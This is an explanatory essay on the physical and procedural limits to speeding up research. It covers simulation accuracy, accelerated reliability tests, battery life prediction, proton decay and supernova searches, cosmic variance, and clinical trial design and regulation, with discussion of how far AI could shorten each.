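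So far, the models have generally not outperformed very simple predictions. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models, and none did better than the simple methods. One such method predicts the effect of perturbing a pair of genes by adding their separate effects. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), a team at Pfizer, also found a simple method that outperformed the leading models. In *Systema*, a test on ten datasets, two kinds of average did about as well as three established methods.

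*VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and three simple baselines on data from seven studies. It tested how well each predicted the 50 genes that would respond most strongly. For new pairs of genes, every model got fewer than ten of the 50 right on average, even when its training data included both genes in other experiments. For new drugs, one of the complex models and one of the baselines predicted the direction of the significant changes correctly about 81% of the time, but their predicted changes were less than a third of the real size. Another baseline got the overall size about right but the direction only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

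Some of the shortfall may come from the measurements, because noise affects which genes appear in the top 50, and even a perfect model would miss some. The choice of score also matters. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that newer tests have found measures on which the large models do better, and it describes the question as open. But collecting more data may not be enough. Mao and colleagues found that adding one dataset to the training material improved all six of their scores on average, while adding a different dataset from the same earlier study made all six worse.

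### Where simulation has saved experiments

Simulation has done much better in robotics, where engineers can write a fairly good model and correct it with a few measurements. In 2018 OpenAI trained software to turn a block in a robotic hand. The software gathered about 100 years of simulated practice in 50 hours, roughly 17,500 times as fast as one real hand could have. Because the simulation was not accurate, OpenAI randomly varied the friction, weights and other properties during training. The real hand then made a median of 13 successful rotations in a row, compared with a median of zero when the software was trained without this variation.

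In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel went further with a racing drone called Swift, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It learned to fly in simulation, and about 50 seconds of real flight gave the team enough data to correct the simulator. The method depends on a realistic simulator, because learning software often finds strategies that work only because of a flaw in the simulation. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, expect the same problem with AI agents that do research. They recommend using simulations to filter hypotheses rather than to replace experiments.

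Aircraft designers have long used simulations in place of some wind tunnel tests. Boeing tested 77 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 767, which first flew in 1981, but only 11 for the 787, which first flew in 2009. Simulation had already eliminated most of the poor designs.

Chemists can screen far more molecules by simulation than by experiment. In 2019 Jiankun Lyu and colleagues used software to estimate how well 138 million molecules would fit a receptor in the brain, then made and tested 549 of them. They found 30 new types of molecule that acted at low concentrations. The software surely rejected many others that would have worked, but this matters little to a chemist who needs only a few good ones.

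How much laboratory work a simulated screen saves depends mainly on how many bad candidates it passes. Suppose ten candidates in 10,000 work, and the simulation passes nine of them along with 5% of the rest. The laboratory then has to test about 509 candidates. If the simulation passes only 0.5% of the bad ones, the laboratory has to test about 59. Luise and colleagues write that present methods often pass too many candidates, a large fraction of which fail in the laboratory, so better approximations would reduce the number of experiments.

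### Checking the simulation

A simulation can give a precise answer that is wrong. Koh and colleagues recalculated published energies for a form of cytochrome P450, an enzyme that breaks down drugs. One published energy was too high by at least 20 kilocalories per mole, twenty times the usual target for accuracy. They found that this type of calculation can settle on the wrong state and still pass strict tests of whether it has finished. A second method revealed the error without an experiment, but two methods that share a mistaken assumption could give the same wrong answer.

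In a physical test in 2009, Boeing engineers loaded the wings of a 787 and found damage near the join with the fuselage that their computer model had not predicted. They had to reinforce the structure, and the first flight slipped from June to December.

Checking a simulation thoroughly can take many experiments. To be 95% confident that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, an investigator needs about 300 independent tests with no errors. She can often run them in one round, and the simulation may then replace thousands of further tests, but only for cases similar to those she checked. When Mao and colleagues tested virtual cell models on cancer cells less like those used in training, the overlap between the predicted and actual top 50 genes fell by 21%. A common measure of overall agreement fell by only 3%, so an investigator relying on it alone would have missed most of the problem.

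DeBardeleben expects new measurements and well-kept old ones to become more valuable as simulations multiply, because scientists need them to learn where the simulations can be trusted. An investigator may need fewer specimens to find a promising alloy but more to check the model used to find it. If the model predicts how the alloy will age over ten years, the most direct check is to examine a similar alloy that is already ten years old.

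## Processes and events that keep their own pace

Researchers can study how an alloy changes over ten years without waiting if they find a ten-year-old specimen, even one that wasn't made for an experiment. Some useful specimens are much older. Sweden and Finland plan to bury nuclear waste in copper canisters that should last 100,000 years. To estimate how fast copper corrodes in wet clay, researchers examined a bronze cannon from the warship *Kronan*, which sank in the Baltic in 1676. Without a suitable old specimen, researchers have to let the process run, speed it up, or predict its outcome from its early stages. For events they cannot cause, they can only wait or watch more places at once.

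### Growth and wear

| Process | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| One division of the bacterium *E. coli* in rich broth | 20 minutes |
| One division of human cells in a dish | about a day |
| Fruit fly, from egg to adult at 25 °C | 10 days |
| Mouse, from conception to breeding age | 10 weeks |
| Life of a laboratory mouse | 2 to 3 years |
| Battery, charged and discharged until it wears out | months to years |
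| Outdoor corrosion trial of a metal | 1 to 20 years |

Bacteria, like laboratories, can increase throughput by overlapping slow processes. *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy its DNA, even though it copies from two places at once at about 1,000 letters a second. It can divide every 20 minutes by starting the next copy before finishing the current one, although each copy still takes about 40 minutes.

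An investigator can also avoid some of the waiting by starting partway through the process. Growing a million human cells from a single cell takes 20 divisions, or about 20 days. If she has a thousand cells in the freezer, she needs only ten divisions. If she can study her question equally well in *E. coli*, she can grow a million cells from one cell in under seven hours.

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, treat cell growth, animal development and tumour progression as non-compressible time, the part of a project that faster work cannot shorten. One of the eight senior researchers they surveyed gave the example of a study that measures an effect three months after an intervention. The paper describes such intervals as fixed whatever the technology, but deliberately leaves out changes of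 method, such as replacing the biological experiment with a simulation. Another such change is to study a shorter-lived animal. Biologists who study ageing often use the worm *C. elegans*, which lives two or three weeks, and can complete dozens of generations of experiments within one mouse's lifetime, although they still need mice to find out which results apply to mammals.

Temperature also affects how fast some living things develop. Fruit flies take about 19 days to develop at 18 °C, nearly twice as long as at 25 °C. Engineers can heat microchips far above these temperatures, but male fruit flies become sterile at around 30 °C, so a biologist can't speed up a breeding experiment much further by heating it.

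### Accelerated tests

Manufacturers often have to find out quickly whether a product will last. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite whose builders have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. Testing more parts at normal stress helps less than one might expect, because good parts rarely fail. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the precision of a reliability estimate depends on the number of failures, so a test in which 5 of 10 parts fail gives more information than one in which 2 of 1,000 do.

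The simplest way to get failures sooner is to remove idle time. A certain washing machine bearing typically lasts 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, it wears out in about 10 months. A machine that bends a piece of metal 50 times a second can bend it a hundred million times in 23 days. This works if the number of cycles before failure doesn't depend on how fast the cycles run. A toaster has to cool between uses, or the test will measure the effect of overheating. Some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster, so a fast test would overestimate how many copies they last for in normal use.

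For failures caused by chemical reactions, engineers commonly use heat. As in transition state theory, the rate depends exponentially on an energy barrier. The Arrhenius formula gives the factor by which heating shortens the time to failure:

AF = exp[(E_a/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_stress)]

E_a is the activation energy in electronvolts (eV), roughly the height of the barrier. T_use and T_stress are the temperatures in kelvin during normal use and during the test, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin.

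Suppose a chip runs at 55 °C and an engineer tests it at 125 °C. If the activation energy E_a is 0.7 eV, the acceleration factor AF is about 78, and 47 days in the oven correspond to ten years of use. If E_a is really 0.6 eV, AF is only about 42, and the same 47 days correspond to 5.4 years. A chip that passed the test could then fail about halfway through its intended ten-year life.

The engineer can estimate E_a by testing at several temperatures and measuring how quickly the lifetime shortens as the temperature rises. The tests can run at the same time, but the cooler ones, which are most like normal use, produce few failures. In one experiment that Escobar and Meeker describe, 14 of 15 electronic devices failed at 80 °C, 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, and none of 30 failed at the intended operating temperature of 10 °C. The results therefore gave almost no direct check on the estimate for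 10 °C.

### When heat causes a different failure

The Arrhenius calculation assumes that heat only speeds up a failure that would have happened anyway. NIST calls this true acceleration and warns that each kind of failure has its own acceleration factor.

Suppose the chip can fail in two ways. In normal use, a crack with an activation energy of 0.3 eV would destroy it after 8 years, and a chemical reaction with an activation energy of 0.7 eV would destroy it after 20. At 125 °C, the crack takes 452 days and the reaction takes 94. The engineer sees the chip fail from the reaction after 94 days, multiplies by 78 and concludes that it will last 20 years. Her arithmetic and her measurement of the activation energy are both correct, but customers' chips will crack after 8 years.

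Heat can also cause failures that would never happen in use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes at six temperatures and two currents. The harshest combination, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes, caused a new kind of failure. Engineers left out those results because including them gave physically impossible estimates of the diodes' life in normal use. In another case, a manufacturer spent heavily to eliminate a failure that only the test could cause. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* accepts that very harsh tests can expose weaknesses in a design. To prove reliability with such tests, though, an engineer has to assume that she has found the dominant failure and that her chosen stress speeds it up.

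The reliability engineer R. A. Evans thought that factors of 10 were reasonable but that much larger ones tended to be "figments of the imagination". By that standard, a ten-year claim needs a one-year test, and the factor of 78 in the example is doubtful. But Evans was warning about unjustified factors, and Escobar and Meeker write that the best justification is detailed knowledge of how the stress affects the failure. A superintelligence with such knowledge could probably rely on larger factors than engineers do today. It could also test each kind of failure under a suitable stress, but it would still have to stay below temperatures at which the material changes. Common lead-free solder melts at about 217 °C, so a test at 300 °C can't show how a solid joint cracks.

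### Predicting a battery's life from its first days

An investigator can sometimes let a process run at its normal speed, stop watching early and predict the outcome. Machine learning made this practical in battery research around 2019. For *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation*, Severson, Attia and colleagues (2019) charged and discharged 124 commercial lithium-ion cells of the same type under 72 fast-charging conditions. They counted a cell as worn out when it held only 80% of its rated charge, which took between 150 and 2,300 cycles.

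Capacity was a poor early sign of how long a cell would last. After 100 cycles, 81% of the cells held slightly more charge than at the start. The way the voltage fell as a cell discharged was a much better sign. The team compared the voltage curves from the 10th and 100th cycles, and the more unevenly the curve had changed, the sooner the cell generally wore out. A likely reason is that part of the negative electrode had stopped working. These cells have more negative electrode than they need, so the damage changes the voltage long before it reduces capacity.

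Severson and colleagues' models predicted a battery cell's life from its first 100 cycles with an error of 9.1%. They could also sort cells into short-lived and long-lived groups from the first five cycles, with an error of 4.9%.

*Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of prediction to search 224 ways of charging a battery in ten minutes. The equipment could test 48 cells at once, and wearing out a cell took about 40 days, so testing every protocol on three cells would have taken 14 rounds, or 560 days. The search took 16 days, in four rounds of four days each. Stopping each test after 100 cycles made the rounds ten times shorter, and software that chose promising protocols cut the number of rounds from 14 to 4, leaving 117 protocols untested. Together these changes made the search 35 times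 faster.

The 16 days do not include the time the earlier project spent wearing out the 41 cells used to train the predictor, or the time the team later spent wearing out 45 more to check nine of the protocols. If each of these steps took about 40 days, the total would be 96 days, still only about a sixth of 560. In that check, the predictor ranked the protocols well but overestimated how long the cells would last, probably because the test cells had aged more in storage than the training cells. The three protocols the software rated highest gave an average life of 895 cycles, compared with 728 for protocols based on earlier research.

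Researchers have since tried to reduce the need for slow tests of each new design. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that was trained on public records of small cylindrical cells and then used on 123 flat cells with at least 20 times the capacity. The flat cells included eight combinations of materials and design. The software selected about half of them for testing, used a physical model to interpret their first 50 cycles, and predicted the lives of the others from how they would be charged and discharged. The average error was 7.2%. The team, which includes employees of the battery maker Farasis, estimates that this method takes 33 days instead of 1,333. *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (Pregowska and Marynowicz, 2026) reports that predictions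 become informative within the first 5 to 20 cycles in several datasets.

All of the software behind these results learned from batteries that had already been worn out. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) notes that such data are scarce and uneven. A new material that wears out in an unfamiliar way may give no early sign that the software recognises. Researchers would then have to wear out at least one batch of cells at the usual pace. Doctors face the same difficulty when they judge a treatment by an early outcome instead of the one that matters to patients.

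### Waiting for a proton to decay

Several theories that unify the forces of nature predict that protons occasionally decay, though nobody has observed a decay. Physicists cannot make a proton decay sooner, but they can watch more protons. Super-Kamiokande, a detector under a mountain in Japan, holds 50,000 tonnes of water surrounded by light sensors. Its analysts usually look for decays only in the inner 22,500 tonnes, which contain about 7.5 × 10³³ protons.

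They measure a search by its exposure, the amount of material multiplied by the time for which they watch it. If protons live for τ years on average, the expected number of recorded decays is

N = ε·n·M·t/τ

where n is the number of protons per tonne, M the mass of the water in tonnes, t the time in years and ε the fraction of decays that the analysis would recognise. The chance of recording none is e^(−N), which falls to 10% when N is 2.3. If physicists record none, they can therefore say with 90% confidence that

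τ > ε·n·M·t/2.3

The limit depends on the mass of water M and the observing time t only through their product, so ten identical tanks would give the same limit in one year as one tank would in ten.

For decay into a positron and a neutral pion, ε is about 0.4, so the formula gives a limit of 2.6 × 10³⁴ years for an exposure of 450,000 tonne-years. The Super-Kamiokande collaboration published a limit of 2.4 × 10³⁴ years from that exposure in 2020. That limit is more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe, but if it were the true lifetime, one proton in the inner tank would decay about every three years.

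The same recordings are used in many other searches. *Search for proton decay via p→e+η and p→μ+η* (2024) gives a limit of 1.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and an eta meson. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) covers decays that produce two pions. Better analysis can also increase the exposure after the data are recorded. *Search for nucleon decay via p→νπ+ and n→νπ0* (2025) gets 484,000 tonne-years from the years when the tank held pure water, while other searches get 401,000 from the same years. The difference matches what analysts gain by including water closer to the walls.

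More exposure helps less when other events look like the one physicists are searching for. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) looked for decays into a positron and a massless particle that leaves no trace. Neutrinos from the atmosphere often produce similar flashes, so the limit was only 1.72 × 10³³ years, about a fourteenth of the limit for the pion decay. When such background events are common, random variation in their number hides a small signal, and the limit improves only as the square root of exposure, so ten times as much water improves it about threefold.

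Super-Kamiokande's successor, Hyper-Kamiokande, will have about 190,000 tonnes of usable water, more than eight times as much. Workers finished excavating its main cavern in 2025, and the collaboration planned at that time to begin observing in 2028. The new detector could match the 401,000 tonne-years in just over two years of running, while Super-Kamiokande needed nearly 18, spread over 24 calendar years.

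### Supernovae

Perhaps two stars in the Milky Way explode as supernovae each century. At that rate, the chance of seeing none in the next 20 years is 67%, and an astronomer who wanted to be 90% sure of seeing at least one would have to wait 115 years.

Astronomers can answer many questions about supernovae by looking at other galaxies instead of waiting for a star to explode in ours. Telescopes now find thousands of supernovae a year because they cover so many galaxies at once. But most of the energy of a collapsing star leaves as neutrinos, which come directly from its core and are much harder to detect from far away. A supernova 10 kiloparsecs away, a typical distance within our galaxy, would produce roughly 5,000 to 10,000 detections in Super-Kamiokande. The same explosion in Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would be 78 times as far away and produce one or two. In 1987 a star exploded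 in a small neighbouring galaxy, and detectors around the world recorded about two dozen of its neutrinos. Physicists still study them because no later supernova has been close enough to provide more.

Physicists can also look for the faint flow of neutrinos that constantly arrives from past explosions of distant stars. In 2020 the Super-Kamiokande collaboration began adding the metal gadolinium to its detector's water to make these neutrinos easier to recognise. They could reveal the average output of a supernova, but not how the output changes from second to second as one star collapses.

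Astronomers can sometimes study an explosion after its direct light has passed the Earth. In 2008 they recorded light from a supernova of 1572 that had bounced off clouds of dust and arrived more than four centuries after the direct light. They used its spectrum to work out what kind of explosion it was. Neutrinos pass straight through dust, so detectors have to be running when they arrive.

### Only one sky

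Cosmologists have a harder problem, because they can observe only one universe from one place. The cosmic microwave background, light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, is very slightly warmer in some directions than in others. Cosmologists sort these variations by angular size using a number l, which corresponds to patches about 180/l degrees across.

For each l, the whole sky provides 2l + 1 independent numbers. Cosmological theories do not predict the numbers themselves, only how widely they should vary on average over many possible skies. When an analyst estimates this spread, measured as a variance, from 2l + 1 numbers, even perfect measurements leave a relative uncertainty of

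√(2/(2l + 1))

Cosmic variance is the uncertainty that remains because we can observe only one sky. For the cosmic microwave background, it is 63% at l = 2, 31% at l = 10, 10% at l = 100 and 3% at l = 1,000, where a higher l means smaller patches of sky. The European satellite Planck, which observed from 2009 to 2013, measured the temperature of this radiation so well that cosmic variance was the main uncertainty up to about l = 1,600. A better telescope could still improve the temperature measurements of smaller patches, but not of the larger ones.

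At l = 2, Planck measured less than a quarter of the variation that the standard theory predicts. If the theory is right, a shortfall that large would happen by chance in about one sky in twenty. The shortfall could be due to chance, or the theory could be wrong about the largest scales. Measuring the same five numbers more precisely would not settle which.

In 1997 Marc Kamionkowski and Abraham Loeb proposed a partial way round the limit. Gas in distant clusters of galaxies scatters the background light, and the polarisation of the scattered light depends on how the sky looks from the cluster. In principle, astronomers could use many clusters to learn about skies that nobody on Earth can see. But the signal is extremely faint, and the sky looks nearly the same from neighbouring clusters, so each adds little new information. Waiting would also bring new light from farther away, but the largest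 patterns would take billions of years to change much.

### What shortens the wait

| What helps | Where it helps | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| More material or more instruments | Proton decay; the light of supernovae | Few other events look the same |
| A faster substitute | Electronics; corrosion; battery wear; some questions about growth and ageing | Someone has shown that the substitute agrees with the slow process |
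| Neither, so far | The development of a particular animal; a detailed neutrino record of a nearby supernova; the largest patterns in the sky | |

Better reasoning helps most with finding early signs that can substitute for a long wait. Batteries needed months of testing until researchers noticed that early voltage measurements could predict how long a battery would last, and a superintelligence might notice similar signs in many other slow processes. It might find some of them in old records without running a new test. It could also design bigger detectors, but it could not make more stars explode nearby.

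When an experiment can't be sped up, investigators can still start it early. In 1879 the botanist William Beal buried 20 bottles of seeds in Michigan to find out how long they would stay alive. His successors dug one up in 2021, and some of the seeds grew. They plan to open the last bottle in 2100. Heat and damp age seeds faster, but checking whether such tests predict survival over two centuries requires seeds that old. A superintelligence could start thousands of slow experiments at once, before it knew which results it would need, instead of waiting for them one after another.

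## Trials on people

Doctors testing a treatment for a slow disease have fewer ways to shorten the wait than engineers testing a chip, who can heat it to make it fail sooner. Doctors also need each person's consent. They usually test a new drug in three phases, first checking its safety and dose in a few dozen people (phase 1), then looking for early signs of benefit in up to a few hundred (phase 2), and finally comparing it with a placebo or the usual treatment in hundreds or thousands (phase 3). A regulator then reviews the results.

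### How many people, and for how long

The length of a phase 3 trial usually depends on how soon enough participants have the outcome that the treatment is meant to prevent, such as a heart attack. For two groups of equal size, the number of outcomes needed is

D = 4(z_a + z_b)²/(ln HR)²

HR is the hazard ratio, the rate of the outcome in the treated group divided by the rate in the other group. z_a sets the risk of a false alarm and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. z_b sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, and is 0.84 for 80%. The formula follows from the averaging rule for noise. The error in ln HR is about 2/√D, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many outcomes.

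A treatment that prevents a fifth of heart attacks has a hazard ratio of 0.8, so a trial must record about 630 heart attacks to detect the effect. If 2% of participants have one each year, that takes roughly 31,500 person-years of follow-up.

| Share of outcomes prevented | Outcomes needed | Person-years at 2% a year | Time with 10,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,830 | 141,000 | 13.5 years |
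| 20% | 630 | 31,500 | 3 years |
| 50% | 65 | 3,300 | 4 months |

Investigators could also get 31,500 person-years by following 126,000 people for three months, but such a trial would be useful only if the treatment acts that quickly. Statins lower cholesterol within weeks, yet they prevent a smaller share of heart attacks in the first year than in later years. If a drug did nothing for a year and then prevented a fifth of heart attacks, a three-month trial would find no effect, however many people took part. Over three years, the overall reduction would be about 13%, and a trial would need about 1,500 heart attacks to detect it reliably.

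Recruitment also lengthens a trial. If participants join at a steady rate and each must be followed for three years on average, the trial lasts three years plus half the recruitment time. With 150 hospitals each enrolling two people a month, recruiting 10,500 people takes 35 months and the trial takes about four and a half years. Ten times as many hospitals would cut the total to just over three years. Even small studies take time. One researcher told Hebenstreit and colleagues that taking blood from 200 people simply takes a certain time.

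### A steroid for COVID-19

A large trial can be very fast when the outcome is common and comes quickly. On 19 March 2020, doctors in the British RECOVERY trial began randomly assigning hospital patients with COVID-19 to different treatments. One was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for about sixty years. According to *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*, the team announced on 16 June, 89 days after the trial began, that the drug saved lives.

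Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) published the details in July. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the 2,104 patients on dexamethasone had died, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received only usual care. Doctors had not been able to tell from earlier evidence whether steroids helped. Many guidelines advised against them, Chinese guidelines recommended them for severe cases, and some hospitals gave them to as many as half their patients.

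Of the 6,425 people in the two groups, 1,592 died. At a death rate of 2% a year, that many deaths would have taken about 12 years.

The trial was also simple to run. Doctors at 176 health service organisations entered each patient on a web form and completed a single follow-up form when the patient left hospital, died or reached day 28. The team took the remaining data from routine health records. The trial used no placebo and tested several treatments at the same time. NATAP, an American treatment information service, notes that about 15% of all COVID-19 patients in British hospitals took part.

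At the start, nobody knew enough about the disease to calculate how many patients the trial needed. A committee that had not seen the results later set a minimum of 2,000 patients on dexamethasone and 4,000 on usual care. It closed recruitment to the dexamethasone group on 8 June, after the group had passed 2,000 patients.

### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

Pfizer and BioNTech needed more people and more time to test their COVID-19 vaccine because their participants were healthy and most never caught the virus.

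| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 April | The study begins |
| 27 July | Its main phase begins |
| 18 November | The companies announce the final result on effectiveness |
| 20 November | They ask for emergency authorisation in the United States |
| 11 December | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants it |

The companies combined all three phases in one study, so they did not have to set up a new trial after each phase (*Vaccine Development against COVID-19*). They planned the main phase for 30,000 people and then enlarged it to 44,000, according to *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines*. Pfizer and BioNTech (2020) expected to make up to 50 million doses by the end of the year, although no regulator had authorised the vaccine. The companies would have wasted these doses if regulators had refused. Making them early let vaccinations start almost as soon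 as regulators agreed, though it did not shorten the trial.

The date of the final analysis in Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine trial depended on how fast participants fell ill. When the companies announced their first results on 9 November, they said they would do this analysis at 164 cases (Pfizer and BioNTech, 2020). Infections were rising so quickly that they had 170 cases nine days later, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many participants, or to follow them for about ten times as long, to record the same number of cases.

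According to the formula, about 37 cases are enough to distinguish a vaccine that prevents 60% of cases from a useless one. The companies needed more cases because the FDA wanted strong evidence that a vaccine prevented at least 30% of cases, not just some.

Amodei thinks even this was too slow, and regulators should arguably have approved the mRNA vaccines in about two months. But participants received their two doses 21 days apart, and the main analysis counted only illnesses that began at least seven days after the second. Even if everyone had received the first dose on the same day, two months would have left only about a month for counting cases. The FDA (2020) also had safety data covering a median of two months after the second dose, and it would have had to accept much less to approve the vaccines that quickly.

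### Slow diseases

Little of this speed carries over to slow diseases such as osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many older women. Teslo (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, explains that a trial has to show that a drug reduces fractures, which are fairly rare even among people at high risk. Phase 3 trials therefore typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

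These trials are slow even though researchers can predict their results unusually well. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause and respond similarly to drugs. Partly for this reason, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development, which she blames on the cost of proving that such drugs work.

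Simple forms and shared comparison groups would make such trials cheaper, and companies could recruit faster. They could also choose participants at higher risk, but the results might not apply to everyone else.

### Surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is an early, easily measured outcome that investigators use in place of the one that matters, as battery researchers use early voltage curves. For osteoporosis, the obvious candidate is bone density, which doctors can scan before a patient breaks a bone.

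A surrogate can predict who will fall ill and still mislead doctors about a treatment. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, doctors gave many of them the drugs encainide and flecainide, which suppress the extra beats, assuming this would prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested that assumption. Investigators first checked that a drug reduced a patient's extra beats, the surrogate, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the drugs had more than doubled the death rate.

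Doctors already knew that such drugs could sometimes trigger dangerous heart rhythms. A better reasoner might therefore have distrusted the surrogate, but would still have needed data on deaths to find out whether the harm outweighed the benefit. A good surrogate has to reflect all the treatment's important effects on the outcome. The best evidence that it does comes from earlier trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, preferably with several kinds of drug.

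Collecting that evidence can be slow for reasons that have little to do with biology. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get regulators to accept bone density as a surrogate for fractures. Teslo attributes the delay to trial data scattered among companies, a lack of funding for work that benefits every company, and an unnecessarily long and opaque approval process. An AI could probably do the analysis quickly, but only after the companies shared their data.

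Surrogates also affect which drugs companies choose to develop. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research that found the FDA relied on short-term surrogates in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers but only about half of those for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study estimated that bringing a treatment to market a year sooner would increase investment by 7% to 23%.

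### Ageing

Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, because proving that a drug extends healthy life could take decades. The time needed depends on how the drug works.

Suppose 2% of a group of 70-year-olds die in the first year, and their death rate doubles every eight years, as it roughly does in adults. If a drug slowed their ageing by a fifth, the treated group's death rate would be only about 5% lower after three years. A three-year trial would need roughly 670,000 people to detect the difference in deaths. A ten-year trial would need about 13,000, because both the drug's effect and the number of deaths grow with time.

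A drug that reversed ageing would be much easier to test. If it quickly gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 62-year-olds, it would halve their risk of dying, and a trial could detect that by following about 4,400 people for one year.

Investigators can also count several outcomes together. The proposed TAME trial of the diabetes drug metformin would follow about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years and record when each first develops one of several age-related diseases or dies. This gives the trial more events to count, but a drug could delay heart disease without slowing ageing in general.

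Amodei suggests that the most important need may be reliable biomarkers of ageing, meaning measurements that a drug could improve only by slowing ageing. The best-known candidates are epigenetic clocks, which estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on DNA. Researchers disagree about what these clocks measure. In the CALERIE trial, about 220 healthy adults either cut their calorie intake for two years or ate as usual. One clock indicated that the diet had slowed ageing by 2% to 3%, but two others showed no significant change.

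Researchers could test ageing clocks on stored blood from old trials. But validating a clock as a surrogate requires treatments already known to change the real outcome, and no drug has yet been proven to slow human ageing. The first such drug may therefore need a long trial, which would show which clocks to trust and so make later trials shorter.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers, so they don't have to wait for people to catch the disease. If half the unprotected volunteers fall ill, about 40 people in each group are enough to detect the effect of a vaccine that prevents 60% of cases. The trial can produce a result within weeks.

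In 2017 researchers in Oxford reported a trial in which about 100 adults swallowed typhoid bacteria to test a vaccine. The vaccine prevented roughly 55% of cases. In a later trial of about 20,000 children in Nepal, where any infections were natural, it prevented about 80%. The small trial had shown that the vaccine worked but underestimated how well, perhaps because the volunteers swallowed a large dose of bacteria.

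Challenge trials also take time to prepare, because researchers have to produce a safe and consistent supply of the germ, find the right dose and get ethical approval. Doctors in London gave the COVID-19 virus to the first volunteers in March 2021, about three months after regulators had authorised the first vaccines. They gave it to 36 young adults to study the infection itself, and about half became infected.

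Ethics committees normally allow challenge trials only when the disease is mild or treatable and the volunteers face little risk. Doctors therefore choose healthy young adults, who may respond differently from the old or frail people who most need protection. A better treatment for an infection could make a challenge trial acceptable, but no committee would let doctors give people cancer or dementia to test a drug.

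### Approval and review

Some delays in trials on people come from paperwork and committees rather than biology. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite average ethics approval times of 50 to 138 days. The RECOVERY team enrolled its first patient nine days after drafting its plan, with approval from both an ethics committee and the British regulator. When Hebenstreit and colleagues asked researchers about ethics approval, four of the seven who answered thought advanced AI could plausibly make it about a hundred times faster.

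After the trials, the FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug within about 12 months of the application, or eight for priority drugs. It authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use in 21 days, but emergency authorisation requires less evidence than a full licence. Before granting the licence in August 2021, the agency wanted more manufacturing data and a longer follow-up, partly to learn whether protection faded.

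These procedures matter most when the trial is short. Suppose a new drug needs 138 days for ethics approval, an 89-day trial like RECOVERY's and a 12-month review. Eliminating both procedures would make the process more than six times faster. With a trial of four and a half years, the process would be only 1.3 times faster.

Several governments have recently tried to reduce the delay:

- In June 2025 the FDA announced a voucher scheme to cut the review of selected drugs from 10 to 12 months to one or two.
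- In September 2025 China's regulator introduced a 30-working-day review for proposed trials of certain new drugs, half the usual limit.
- In February 2026 FDA leaders wrote that one main trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough for approval. The agency had usually asked for two.
- In April 2026 new British regulations wrote into law a combined review by the regulator and an ethics committee.

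Dropping the second trial saves less time than it might seem, because companies often run the two at once. It also removes a safeguard, since a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial in one trial but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance in both. To compensate, the FDA can ask for a stronger result from a single trial.

Teslo would go further with early trials. In Australia, most can start once an ethics committee approves them and the investigators notify the regulator. In the United States, investigators typically need an ethics board's approval and must also apply to the FDA. Industry leaders told Teslo informally that Australian trial sites can start giving people a drug in about half the time American sites need.

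### Could better science replace large trials?

Amodei accepts that bureaucracy slows trials down, but he thinks that much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. He notes that the average cancer drug extends life by only a few months. The event formula supports his view, since a trial of a drug that prevents half of all outcomes needs to record about a tenth as many outcomes as a trial of one that prevents a fifth. He also expects AI to develop better cell and animal models, or even simulations, so that researchers need fewer attempts in people. In a later interview, he guessed that trials might take one year.

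Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About 10% of drugs that enter clinical trials succeed. If AI raised this to 50%, companies would need about two attempts per success instead of ten, but each trial could still take as long as before. In a three-year fracture trial, for example, investigators would still have to wait for fractures to occur, however confident they were in the drug.

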